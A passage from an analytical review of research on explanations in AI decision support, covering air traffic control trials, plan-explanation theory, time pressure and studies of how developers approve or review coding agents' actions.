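- The storyboard showed the solution as a sequence of pictures, with an alternative that would also work and a "limit" solution for a controller who delayed.

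In each scenario, participants first watched 45 seconds of traffic. They then saw one of the displays for up to 60 seconds, and could move on after 30. Finally, they drew the solution they would use and filled in a questionnaire. Each person saw each display three times, the first time as a warm-up, and the researchers varied the order.

Every significant difference in the table of ratings favours the solution-only display. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the displays had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

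| Rating | Who | Against the heat map | Against the storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the solution | Everyone | Not significant | p = 0.030 |
| Acceptability of the tool | Everyone | p = 0.033 | p < 0.001 |
| Acceptability of the tool | Experts | p = 0.021 | p = 0.002 |
| Usability | Everyone | Not significant | p = 0.049 |
| Usability | Experts | Not significant | p < 0.001 |
| Trust in the solution | Everyone | Not significant | Not significant |

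Participants reported understanding the advice best when they had the least explanation of it. On a scale of 1 to 5, experts rated their understanding of how the advice had come about at an average of 4.0 with the solution alone, 3.5 with the heat map and 3.2 with the storyboard. The students' averages were 4.4, 4.1 and 3.7. Perhaps participants could work out a convincing reason from the paths, or the richer displays made them aware of things they didn't understand. The ratings measured only how well participants felt they understood, and nobody tested whether they could predict the algorithm's next proposal.

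In the interviews, all 11 experts preferred the solution alone. They found it straightforward, and it let them decide faster. One also liked the idea of the heat map. Six students chose the solution alone for future use, three chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard. Hurter and colleagues write that students generally favoured the heat map for its visual appeal, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers. The students who preferred the heat map said that it let them find their own solution instead of pointing them to one.

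Experts tended to compare the advice with their own solution and assume that theirs was better. Students treated the two as equal, and their trust ratings were higher (p = 0.009). Students also said most often that a proposal unlike their own made them doubt themselves. The experts' reluctance was also practical, with one participant unwilling to accept someone else's solution because there might be no quick way to recover if it went wrong. Most participants saw little use for the advice when only two aircraft were in conflict, but thought the solution-only display could help with three or more.

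The minimum viewing time limits what these preferences can show about live work. Participants had to look at the display for at least 30 seconds, during which an airliner at 480 knots covers 4 nautical miles. A controller on duty could glance at a heat map for three seconds or ignore it. The participants also had only one conflict to solve and no other traffic to manage, which would normally make a detailed display easier to tolerate. The experts still disliked it, but they had received little training with the new displays, and the solution-only display resembled tools they already knew. Hurter and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also report no safety scores for the solutions participants drew, so the trial can't show which display led to better decisions.

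### Training with rich displays and working with sparse ones

Several ARTIMATION participants suggested that trainees could learn with the richer displays until they understood and trusted the algorithm, then move to sparser ones for real operations. Experts in particular said they would need to know more about how the algorithm worked before they could trust it. Hurter and colleagues took up the suggestion. They recommended against giving explanations when controllers must decide very quickly, but still saw a use for explanations in training, in development and after operations.

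The participants did not agree on which display would be best for training. Two also warned against introducing AI advice too early, because trainees might copy the software's strategy before developing their own. The trial did not test the suggestion of training with the heat map, since nobody learned with it and then worked without it. The suggestion came from people who had spent under two hours with the system.

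Engineers have made a similar distinction. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes an AI agent with a replay view, in which an instructor can move back and forth along a timeline to see how the agent classified each conflict, which strategy it selected and how the flight plans changed. Its developers consider this much detail essential for validation and building trust, but an unnecessary burden in routine operations. Their view explains a design choice but is not a new test of the idea.

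### Brain recordings that point the other way

The ARTIMATION team also recorded participants' brain activity using electroencephalography (EEG). They calculated an "approach-withdrawal" index from the difference between right and left frontal activity, and interpreted a higher value as greater acceptance.

The index was highest for the richer displays. Among students, it was higher for the heat map than for the solution alone (p = 0.1) or the storyboard (p = 0.07). Among experts, it was higher for the storyboard than for the solution alone (p = 0.088). None of these differences reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the two groups favoured different displays. Hurter and colleagues suggest that the recordings captured an immediate reaction, whereas the questionnaires reflected longer thought about whether a display would work in practice. A display that attracts someone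 at first sight can still take too long to read.

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in a later paper, *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (*Brain Informatics*). They report that the heat map reduced mental workload and made people more willing to use the system. They describe the same 21 people, algorithm and simulator, and direct readers to the ARTIMATION project's data files, so this is not an independent replication. They leave out the storyboard and compare only the heat map with the solution alone.

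Cartocci and colleagues measured workload by dividing one kind of brain activity at the front of the head, which rises with effort, by another kind towards the back, which falls with effort. This ratio was lower with the heat map (p = 0.034), by about the same amount for experts and students. But the choice of display accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the ratio, and most of the rest came from differences between people. People may have needed less effort because the heat map made the problem clearer, or they may have studied it less closely. The researchers acknowledge that they have no data on speed, accuracy or errors, which they would need to tell these possibilities apart.

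The result on willingness to use the system is harder to accept. Both papers combine ratings of the same two statements, one about wanting to keep using the tool and one about liking its interface. Hurter and colleagues found that the solution alone scored significantly higher than the heat map, while Cartocci and colleagues found the reverse (p = 0.048) and do not explain the difference. Unless they used different subsets of the answers, one of the papers must have the direction wrong. Every expert interviewed preferred the solution alone, which better fits the earlier finding by Hurter and colleagues. The workload result may still be sound, but it is the only statistically significant result in the brain data that is not directly contradicted.

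### Explanations that reveal a disagreement

The experts in ARTIMATION compared the software's advice with their own. A third European project, MAHALO, tested the effect of advice that resembles what the controller would have done. Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32 (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*). The project's guidelines, *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), give 35 controllers in the abstract and 36 in the text. By any of these counts it was the largest of the trials, and the participants averaged between 16 and 22 years of experience.

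Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later they came back to supervise an AI agent that did the routine work and proposed a turn for each conflict. The advice came from one of three sources: a model of that controller's own habits, a model of the group's habits, or an algorithm that ignored both and looked for an efficient solution. Each source appeared with three levels of transparency:

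- a line showing the proposed heading
- the line with a diagram of the speeds and headings that would avoid or cause a conflict
- the line and diagram with a text explanation, including the separation that the system was aiming for

Each controller worked with all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios. The researchers recorded whether the controller accepted, adjusted or changed the advice, and how long this took. MAHALO therefore has the behavioural data that ARTIMATION lacks.

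More transparency had no significant overall effect on any measure, including acceptance, reported understanding, response time and workload. The extra diagram and text did not clearly cause the slowdown that the ARTIMATION experts feared from richer displays. The study analysed data from 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. The controllers also saw the same two scenarios nine times each and may have stopped reading the explanations after the first few.

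Personalised advice did better in Sweden but not consistently in Italy. In one Italian scenario, controllers rated the efficient algorithm's advice as closer to their own preferences than the advice modelled on them. The researchers had too little data to train the personal models by machine learning, so they had derived them from patterns in a handful of repeated solutions. Many controllers hadn't solved the same conflict the same way twice.

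A clearer pattern appeared when Westin and colleagues grouped the controllers by how much separation they preferred to leave. In one Italian scenario, the efficient algorithm aimed for 7.7 miles. With the fullest explanation, controllers who usually left about that much typically accepted the figure unchanged, while the others altered it by a median of 2.6 miles (p < 0.001). In the other Italian scenario, controllers whose habits were further from the algorithm's agreed with it more than the rest did when they saw only the line. They agreed with it less than the rest when they had the fullest explanation, but that difference was not significant.

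An explanation could therefore make controllers less willing to accept advice by showing them that they disagreed with it. Suppose the software's turn would take the northbound airliner 9 miles behind the other one. A controller who normally leaves 6 miles may accept the turn if the display shows only a line, but reading "target separation 9 miles" gives them a reason to turn the aircraft less. If success were measured by acceptance, this would count as a failure of the explanation, even though the controller is making a better-informed decision. Westin and colleagues argue for judging transparency by whether it helps the user decide if the advice suits the situation.

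The pattern is uncertain. Seven measures, three levels of transparency and four scenarios allow 84 comparisons between the two groups of controllers, with only seven or nine people in each group. Eleven comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about four, but the measures overlap and some of the eleven are probably false positives.

Cocchioni and colleagues conclude from MAHALO that transparency is most useful when the controller and the system disagree, and unnecessary as long as the system is "doing the right thing". Some of the controllers interviewed by Fennedy and colleagues likewise said they wanted reasons when the advice differed from their plan. But the MAHALO data don't establish that transparency is unnecessary the rest of the time. In that trial "the right thing" mostly meant what the controller would have done anyway, and a system that shares a controller's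 habits can also share the controller's mistakes. The controller also needs some way to tell whether the system is doing the right thing, even if that is only the resulting separation, which would be enough in time-critical situations according to the guidelines.

### Controllers who kept asking

Controllers in a more recent British study kept questioning the software throughout. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while watching two AI agents run a simulated sector. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and decides one instruction at a time, while the other, Falcon, uses optimisation to plan for many aircraft together. For a selected aircraft, both agents highlighted the traffic that limited what it could safely do, and Falcon also drew its plans.

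The highlighting let controllers find specific faults. Hawk treated one aircraft as a risk because another was catching up with it, but the second was only 12 knots faster and would close the gap by just a mile every five minutes. The controllers judged that the slower aircraft had never really been relevant. They were also baffled when Hawk kept giving headings to another aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation.

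The controllers found Falcon harder to follow. They saw the benefit of complete plans, but one said the display was "a lot to interpret". Their trust depended largely on whether the agents controlled traffic as a competent colleague would, so they might not trust an agent even if it was safe and easy to understand. Trust fell when an agent repeatedly failed to plan early enough for a pair of aircraft.

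This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding from TAPAS. The researchers had asked people to comment aloud, and the controllers weren't responsible for the traffic, so they had a reason to ask questions and the attention to spare. The result does suggest that controllers who understand how a system works may still ask questions if its decisions look unprofessional. Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary and don't report how many controllers took part.

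The published results from these projects do not include logs of how often controllers opened optional explanations. In ARTIMATION and MAHALO the explanations appeared automatically, and the evidence from TAPAS consists of what observers saw and users said. People do not always predict correctly what they will consult. A flow manager who says in an interview that nobody needs the calculation steps might open them the first time a solution delays 60 flights for no obvious reason. Logging each opening over several months, along with what happened just before it, would show whether users stop looking for explanations after training or only do so less often.

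### Controllers' worries about losing skill

Controllers in both TAPAS and ARTIMATION worried about how years of relying on such tools would affect them. In TAPAS, they considered automation levels 1 and 2 feasible for conflict resolution but were divided about level 3. They said that someone who only monitors would gradually lose the expertise needed to take over. They wanted warnings when the system was malfunctioning and enough training to regain control. ARTIMATION participants said that controllers who trusted a tool might start to follow its suggestions without checking them.

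The TAPAS team ran some level 3 exercises in which the software malfunctioned. In every run, the controller noticed and solved the remaining conflicts. Valle and colleagues expected this because the participants were well trained. The participants also still did the job by hand, so the exercises couldn't test whether a controller who had mostly watched the software for five years would do as well.

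If this worry is justified, the preference for sparse displays may also be an unreliable guide in the long run. The TAPAS controllers said they could manage with a few fields because their experience supplied the rest. If that experience fades, "left 10 degrees" and "3 miles" will mean less to the reader, and the display that suited controllers in 2022 may be too sparse for their successors.

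## Why users stop asking once they understand how a system works

The flow managers in TAPAS stopped looking into the explanations once they understood the software's approach, but the published results don't show why. Perhaps the software no longer surprised them, or reading the explanations was no longer worth the effort. They may have judged the proposed delays directly, from their own experience of traffic, or the software may have been right so often that they saw no need to check. Their behaviour would look the same in each case, but the four causes lead to different predictions about what would make users start asking again and whether they would notice a mistake in the meantime.

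### Questions that begin with a surprise

Miller used model reconciliation to explain why teammates with a shared plan need only short answers. The idea comes from research on robots that plan their own actions. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats an explanation as a correction to the user's mental model. The user needs an explanation only if the robot's plan looks wrong or inefficient according to that model.

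In their formal version, a planning model consists of a starting situation, a goal, and a set of actions with their costs, preconditions and effects. Let R be the robot's model and H the user's idea of it. C(π, H) is the cost of a plan π according to H, and it is infinite if H implies that the plan can't reach the goal. C*(H) is the cost of the cheapest plan that H allows. The difference can be called the gap:

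gap(H) = C(π, H) − C*(H)

The robot's plan is the best one under R, so its gap there is zero. If the gap under H is also zero, the user can't think of a better plan and has nothing to ask. Otherwise, the user sees a better plan and wonders why the robot didn't choose it. An explanation is a set of corrections that make H match R on particular points and reduce the gap under H. A complete explanation reduces that gap to zero.

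Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before moving, or it may topple over. Fetch has to carry a block to another location. The user doesn't know three facts:

- Fetch can move only with its arm tucked in.
- Fetch can move only with its body lowered.
- Tucking in the arm also lowers the body.

The user therefore expects three actions: pick up the block, move, and put it down. Fetch plans four, because it tucks in its arm before moving. If each action counts as 1, the gap is 4 − 3 = 1. Telling the user that Fetch can move only with its arm tucked in closes the gap, because the shortest plan the user can now think of also has four actions.

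Learning more may undo that short explanation. If the user later hears that the body must be lowered too, but still doesn't know that tucking in the arm lowers it, the plan will look impossible. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if learning about the remaining differences can't undo it. For this task, a monotonic explanation must include the fact that tucking in the arm lowers the body, along with at least one of the two requirements for moving. An instructor has time to teach all three facts, which would also prepare the user for other tasks, but someone supervising the robot at work may have time for only one.

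If this account is right, training reduces questions by removing differences between the two models. Trained users should be able to predict roughly what the system will propose, and they should ask again when it proposes something they didn't expect.

The evidence for this prediction is thin. Chakraborti and colleagues tested how efficiently their algorithms found explanations for computer-generated problems, not when people ask for them. They also assumed that the robot knows the user's model and that the user can work out the best plan as well as the robot can. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a later book on the same approach, the process starts with the user asking "why this plan?", so the theory explains more about the answer than about what prompts the question. Even the answer is not fully settled, because there can be several equally short explanations and users value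 some more than others, according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020).

One study of a data-analysis tool, *XNLI* (2023), counts against the idea that people ask only when surprised. The tool turned questions in ordinary English into charts and could show how it had interpreted each question. Participants used these explanations about equally often for unexpected results (79 of 95, or 83%) and expected ones (125 of 149, or 84%). When they had expected the result, they mostly wanted to confirm that the tool had understood them. But they were using the tool in a study and may not yet have trusted their own expectations, so the idea might still hold for someone who has used such a tool for a year.

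Research on human teams is closer to the situation of a trained user. Serfaty and Kleinman (1990), in *Adaption processes in team decisionmaking and coordination*, drew on six years of experiments to propose that as workload rises, teams move from explicit coordination, in which people pass on information when asked, to implicit coordination, in which they anticipate what their colleagues need. Entin and Serfaty (1999) then trained teams to make this shift, and those teams performed better than teams without the training. More implicit coordination was also associated with fewer errors under heavy workload.

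Researchers often use the anticipation ratio, the number of all messages divided by the number of requests, to measure how much team members give each other information before being asked. A team that exchanges 60 messages, 10 of them requests, has a ratio of 6. If only 5 of the 60 are requests, the ratio is 12, although the team is communicating just as much. People who ask fewer questions may therefore need just as much information, because their colleagues may be giving it to them before they ask. Similarly, a controller may never ask how close two aircraft will pass because the figure is always on the screen, but would start asking if it were removed.

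### When reading is worth the effort

Even a user who is curious about an advisory may decide that reading the reasons would take too long. This can be written as a comparison of cost and benefit. Reading an explanation pays when

p(1 − k)dL > c

Here p is the chance that the advisory is wrong, k is the share of wrong advisories the user catches unaided, and d is the chance that reading exposes one the user would otherwise miss. L is the loss avoided by catching an error, and c is the effort of reading, which must be in the same unit as L, such as minutes of work.

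Suppose that 2% of advisories are wrong, an error wastes 100 minutes, and reading the explanation takes half a minute and exposes half the errors the user would otherwise miss. These numbers are made up for illustration.

| User and advisory | p | k | Benefit of reading | Worth a cost of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, ordinary advisory | 0.02 | 0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Trained user, ordinary advisory | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.2 | No |
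| Trained user, advisory that looks odd | 0.10 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Yes |
| User who thinks k is 0.8 when it is really 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Yes, but the user expects only 0.2 |

With these numbers, an ordinary explanation is no longer worth reading once the user can catch half the errors unaided, because the user then has less to gain from the same explanation. A trained user should still read the explanation when an advisory looks suspicious or the stakes are unusually high. They might also read every explanation if each took only six seconds, because c would then be 0.1. Urgency raises c, which makes reading less worthwhile.

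The last row shows the weakness of leaving the decision to the user, who can only estimate k. Someone who overestimates their ability to spot errors will skip explanations they should read. The inequality also leaves out what people learn from reading explanations. An explanation that isn't worth opening for today's advisory may still be worth studying in training, because it raises k for every later advisory.

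*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar cost-benefit argument in five online experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. The researchers measured how often people accepted a wrong suggestion.

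- **Harder mazes.** Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. The drawn route made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in hard ones, which were 50 squares wide.
- **Explanations that took more effort.** When the researchers wrote the route out in words, such as "left, up, right", people accepted more wrong suggestions than with the drawing. They did no better than people who had no explanation.
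- **More obvious mistakes.** When the display coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version.
- **More money.** People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

These changes match terms in the inequality fairly well. A harder maze lowers k, because people find fewer errors by themselves. Written directions raise c, colouring the mistake raises d, and a larger bonus raises L. In the fifth experiment, people also valued explanations more when they were easier to understand or came with harder mazes.

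But Vasconcelos and colleagues didn't follow people as they became skilled, so they didn't test the most important change here, k rising with training. Errors were also unusually easy to prove in their mazes, because a route through a wall must be wrong. A controller who reads why the software preferred a left turn may find no equally conclusive evidence of an error.

Newer evidence comes from coding agents, AI tools that write software and run commands for a developer. Many ask the developer for permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The inequality would predict this difference if a bad plan wastes more work than a typical bad command. The comparison isn't a clean test, because plans may also be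 wrong more often, and developers may reject a plan just to ask for a change.

### Experts who judge the action itself

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult decisions. Most of the time, the commanders had recognised the kind of fire they were facing and thought of a suitable action almost at once, without comparing options. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making.

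An expert who recognises a situation knows which cues matter, which goals are realistic, what should happen next and what usually works. If there is time, the expert imagines carrying out the action and looks for problems. They go ahead if it seems workable, and otherwise change it or think of another. When events don't develop as expected, they reconsider what kind of situation it is.

A controller could treat an advisory in much the same way. They see two aircraft converging at right angles, read "left 10 degrees", imagine the northbound aircraft passing behind the other and accept the turn. They can do this without knowing how the algorithm compared its options. They need the proposed action and enough information to imagine its effect, which is close to the short list of fields the TAPAS controllers said they would keep.

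On this account, how much explanation users want depends on their experience of the work, whereas under model reconciliation it depends on their knowledge of the software. An expert should therefore want few reasons even from an unfamiliar system. The ARTIMATION experts had too little time with the displays to learn much about the algorithm, yet they preferred the solution alone, which fits this account. But most of the students chose it too, so expertise can't be the whole reason.

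Data from coding agents suggest that people who know the work can delegate more of it without losing control of the result. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. One instruction from an expert led to about 12 agent actions, compared with five for a novice. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in verified success, compared with 4% of novices'.

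Expertise here meant knowledge of the particular task, so an accountant with no programming experience could count as an expert on a script that reconciles accounts. The comparison is partly circular because Claude itself rated each person's expertise from the transcript, and one of its criteria was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. Some users may have looked more expert because their sessions went well.

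Recognition is a limited check on automation. Klein's commanders usually thought of the action themselves, but an advisory comes from outside and may stop the operator from thinking of anything else. An operator who imagines the result of a turn can also see that it will work without knowing whether it is the best one available. Some proposals are too large to imagine. A controller can picture one aircraft passing behind another, but a flow manager can't picture the effects of delaying 60 flights, which may be why the flow managers in TAPAS asked for totals by sector.

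### A good record in place of inspection

People also learn about a system by watching how often it is right. Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017) found in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* that an operator's trust in a technology changes with repeated use and eventually stabilises. The flow managers likewise trusted CASA, their existing delay algorithm, because of its results.

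In the inequality, a good record lowers the user's estimate of p, while training raises k. Either can make reading seem unnecessary. But when an advisory is wrong, a user with a high k will probably catch the error, while one who stopped checking because errors are rare will probably miss it.

A record also has to be long before it is good evidence of reliability. If 2% of advisories are wrong and errors occur independently, 36% of users will see no errors in their first 50 advisories, and 13% will see none in their first 100. Users also count errors they don't notice as successes, which makes the record look better than it is. A system that has done well in ordinary traffic may still do badly in a thunderstorm.

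Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

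Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and a useful reminder that fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less oversight. But an agent that runs without stopping also gives users more to interrupt, so the interruption rate could rise even if they were paying no more attention. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), but another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

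Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the product requires manual approval until users change the default setting. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users, and some may have been willing to delegate from the start. The data show that approval habits differ with experience, but not whether experienced users catch more of the agent's mistakes.

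A more concerning study, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of the reviewers' experience to 0.79 in the last tenth.

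Yu and colleagues consider whether reviewers approved more of the agents' code because they had learned that the agents deserved more trust, because they had too much work, or out of habit. They favour habit combined with a growing workload, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Approvals of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient overall.

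The fall in comments is weaker evidence of habit than it appears, because even careful reviewers approve good code more often and comment on it less. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. They found that approvals followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is some evidence that better code was not the whole explanation. But reviewers could also have learned to give the agents suitable work.

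A person can review one kind of output carefully and approve another without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than those who didn't. They may have known which actions were harmless, or their knowledge may not have affected how they responded to requests. Self-reports can't distinguish between these explanations.

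### Telling understanding from habit

Counting how often users open explanations is not enough to tell whether they stopped asking because they understand the system. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) compared clicks and mouse movements in a fairness assessment tool with how well people understood it, and found no correlation. Some participants opened details out of curiosity and others out of confusion, and the log recorded both the same way. Others hurried through the tutorial and later returned to the general explanation when they were unsure.

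Logs from other systems show that people's use of explanations varies widely. In a tutoring system described in *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), 24 students opened explanations for about three quarters of the hints they received, usually starting with the first or second hint. In the experiment in *Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System* (2018), readers of a live news app who looked at the reasons for its recommendations saw fewer than two reasons each on average. This difference fits the cost-benefit account, because an unexplained hint may hold up a student's work, while a reader loses almost nothing when a recommended article is unexplained.

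Knowledge may also reduce how often people use explanations. In *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* (2021), 48% of the people who could open extra detail did so, and they were less familiar with charts and other visualisations than those who did not (p = 0.024). None of these logs tracks the same people from their first week to their hundredth, so they cannot show whether people stop asking.

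A better test would combine such logs with questions and planted errors. The table lists the results to expect under each explanation for a user's silence.

| Test | Real understanding | Habit | Misplaced confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask users to predict the next proposal | Mostly right | Could be right or wrong | Sure of the answer but often wrong |
| Plant wrong advisories | Users catch most of them | Users miss more as the session goes on | Users miss the kinds they believe the system can't get wrong |
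| Log when they open explanations | Mostly after odd proposals | Rarely, even after odd proposals | Rarely, because odd proposals seem normal to them |
| Give them a break or a reminder to check | Little change | They catch more errors | Little change |

Anthropic ran an experiment with planted errors, although it was promoting an automated replacement for manual approval at the time. It hired 1,053 paid testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. It found that testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

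Better understanding probably doesn't explain that fall, because testers who had learned more about the agent should have been at least as likely to reject an obviously dangerous command. Habit or fatigue is a more likely cause. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers, and all the testers knew they weren't risking anything of their own. Even so, the experiment measured whether people caught dangerous commands, which approval rates and surveys can't show.

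A similar experiment with operators would need two kinds of planted error. Some errors should be visible in the proposed action, such as a turn towards a third aircraft. A controller with good judgement should catch these without opening the explanation. Others should be visible only in the explanation, such as a turn that looks safe but that the software calculated from an outdated flight plan. Operators who catch the first kind but miss the second know their work well but have stopped reading explanations too early.

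## What time pressure does to the use of explanations

Operators may also skip an explanation because they have no time for it. How much time they have depends on how often the system gives advice and how long each decision takes.

### A time budget for one controller

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a controller spends 240 seconds of a ten-minute period on radio calls, coordination with other sectors and scanning the display. That leaves 360 seconds for the software's advisories. Each advisory takes 30 seconds to assess and act on, and its full explanation takes another 20 seconds to read. If there are n advisories, the controller has an average of 360/n − 30 seconds to read each explanation.

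| Advisories in ten minutes | Seconds to assess and act on them all | Seconds left over | Reading time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 240 | 60 seconds |
| 7 | 210 | 150 | 21 seconds |
| 10 | 300 | 60 | 6 seconds |
| 12 | 360 | 0 | None |

The controller can read every explanation when there are seven advisories or fewer. With ten, the controller has time to read either three full explanations or a five-second reason for each advisory. With twelve, there is no time to read anything.

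Advisories also tend to come in bunches, so the average is too optimistic. Suppose three arrive at 0:00, 0:40 and 1:15. A controller who skips the explanations can start on each advisory as it arrives, but one who reads them all starts on the second 10 seconds late and the third 25 seconds late. For the two airliners six minutes from conflict, a 25-second delay would reduce separation by less than half a mile. If the third conflict were only a minute away, the same delay could rule out the best solution.

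A reason that takes five seconds to read would save time overall if it cut the assessment from 30 seconds to 20, even in the busiest period. The budget leaves out any such saving because it counts only the time that reading adds.

Experiments on time pressure measure whether people read the explanation, follow the advice, and catch its errors. These outcomes don't have to change together. Someone who stops reading and accepts all the advice will catch no errors, but may still do better overall if the system is more accurate than they are.

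### Whether people read the explanation

The format of an explanation greatly affects how long people spend on it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how long participants took to make a second decision after seeing an AI's suggestion. Compared with no explanation, they took 1.9 times as long when the display highlighted the important features, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart, and 4.0 times as long with a written explanation. These times include thinking as well as reading.

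Participants also took only about half as long when the AI agreed with their first answer. This is an efficient use of limited time, and it is consistent with controllers wanting reasons mainly when the advice differed from their plan. But it means that people look least closely when the AI agrees with them, even if both are wrong.

Generated text can take more of an operator's time than an experiment records. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared predictions alone with predictions accompanied by written explanations in different styles. The style changed how often people relied on the AI but not their overall accuracy, and people responded much more slowly to the most persuasive style. The text appeared word by word and timing began only when it was complete, so the recorded times exclude a wait that an operator would also face.

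Neither experiment tracked what people looked at. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) came closer in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*. They had 45 novices search X-ray images for guns and knives through a small movable window. An automated aid, right 85% of the time, indicated whether the bag contained a weapon. Participants had either 5 or 10 seconds for each bag. When there was no weapon, those with 5 seconds uncovered less of the image before deciding.

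Someone searching for a knife can stop once they find one, but they have to look everywhere to rule one out. Checking that a proposed turn conflicts with no other aircraft also requires a complete search. The aid gave no explanation, so the result concerns how people check the evidence itself, which may matter more than checking an explanation when time is short.

### Whether people follow the advice

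In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked online participants to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying logical rules to their symptoms. An AI suggested a medicine and gave a short reason that participants could check against the rules. In 60% of cases it suggested the best medicine, in 20% an inferior one that would still work, and in 20% a wrong one.

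In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either without a timer or with a 60-second countdown for each patient, which they could overrun. Some received no advice, some saw it at the start, and some saw it only after giving their own answer. Another group, omitted from the table, received a mixture. Accuracy is the average score, where an inferior medicine earned half a point.

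| Advice | Countdown | Accuracy | Seconds per patient | Wrong or inferior advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| At the start | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| At the start | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| After a first answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| After a first answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Among people who saw the advice at the start, the countdown increased overreliance from 41% to 59% (p = 0.008) but hardly changed accuracy. At the average speeds in the table, a person shown advice at the start would treat about 16 patients in 20 minutes without the countdown and 29 with it. Their total score would rise from about 12 points to 22, but the points lost to mistakes would also double, from about 4 to 8. Whether the higher score justifies the extra mistakes depends on how serious the mistakes are, since in work such as air traffic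 control, handling more aircraft can't make up for a collision.

The first experiment, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without a countdown. The countdown did not significantly increase overreliance on advice shown at the start (p = 0.13), possibly because people kept working quickly after it was removed. If operators do the same, those who stop checking in a busy hour may not start again when traffic eases.

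Time pressure can also make people follow advice less. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separated the time for studying a problem from the time for making the final decision. Participants answered first and then saw the AI's suggestion. They were more likely to follow it when they had more time for the final decision. The effect of the initial study time depended on the task.

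Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, contrast this with an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people saw the AI's prediction first and extra time helped them move away from wrong predictions. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting point, explains both results, because people in a hurry keep whichever answer they had first, whether it was the AI's or their own. In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure also accepted more bad advice when they saw it at the start than when they saw it after answering (p = 0.04).

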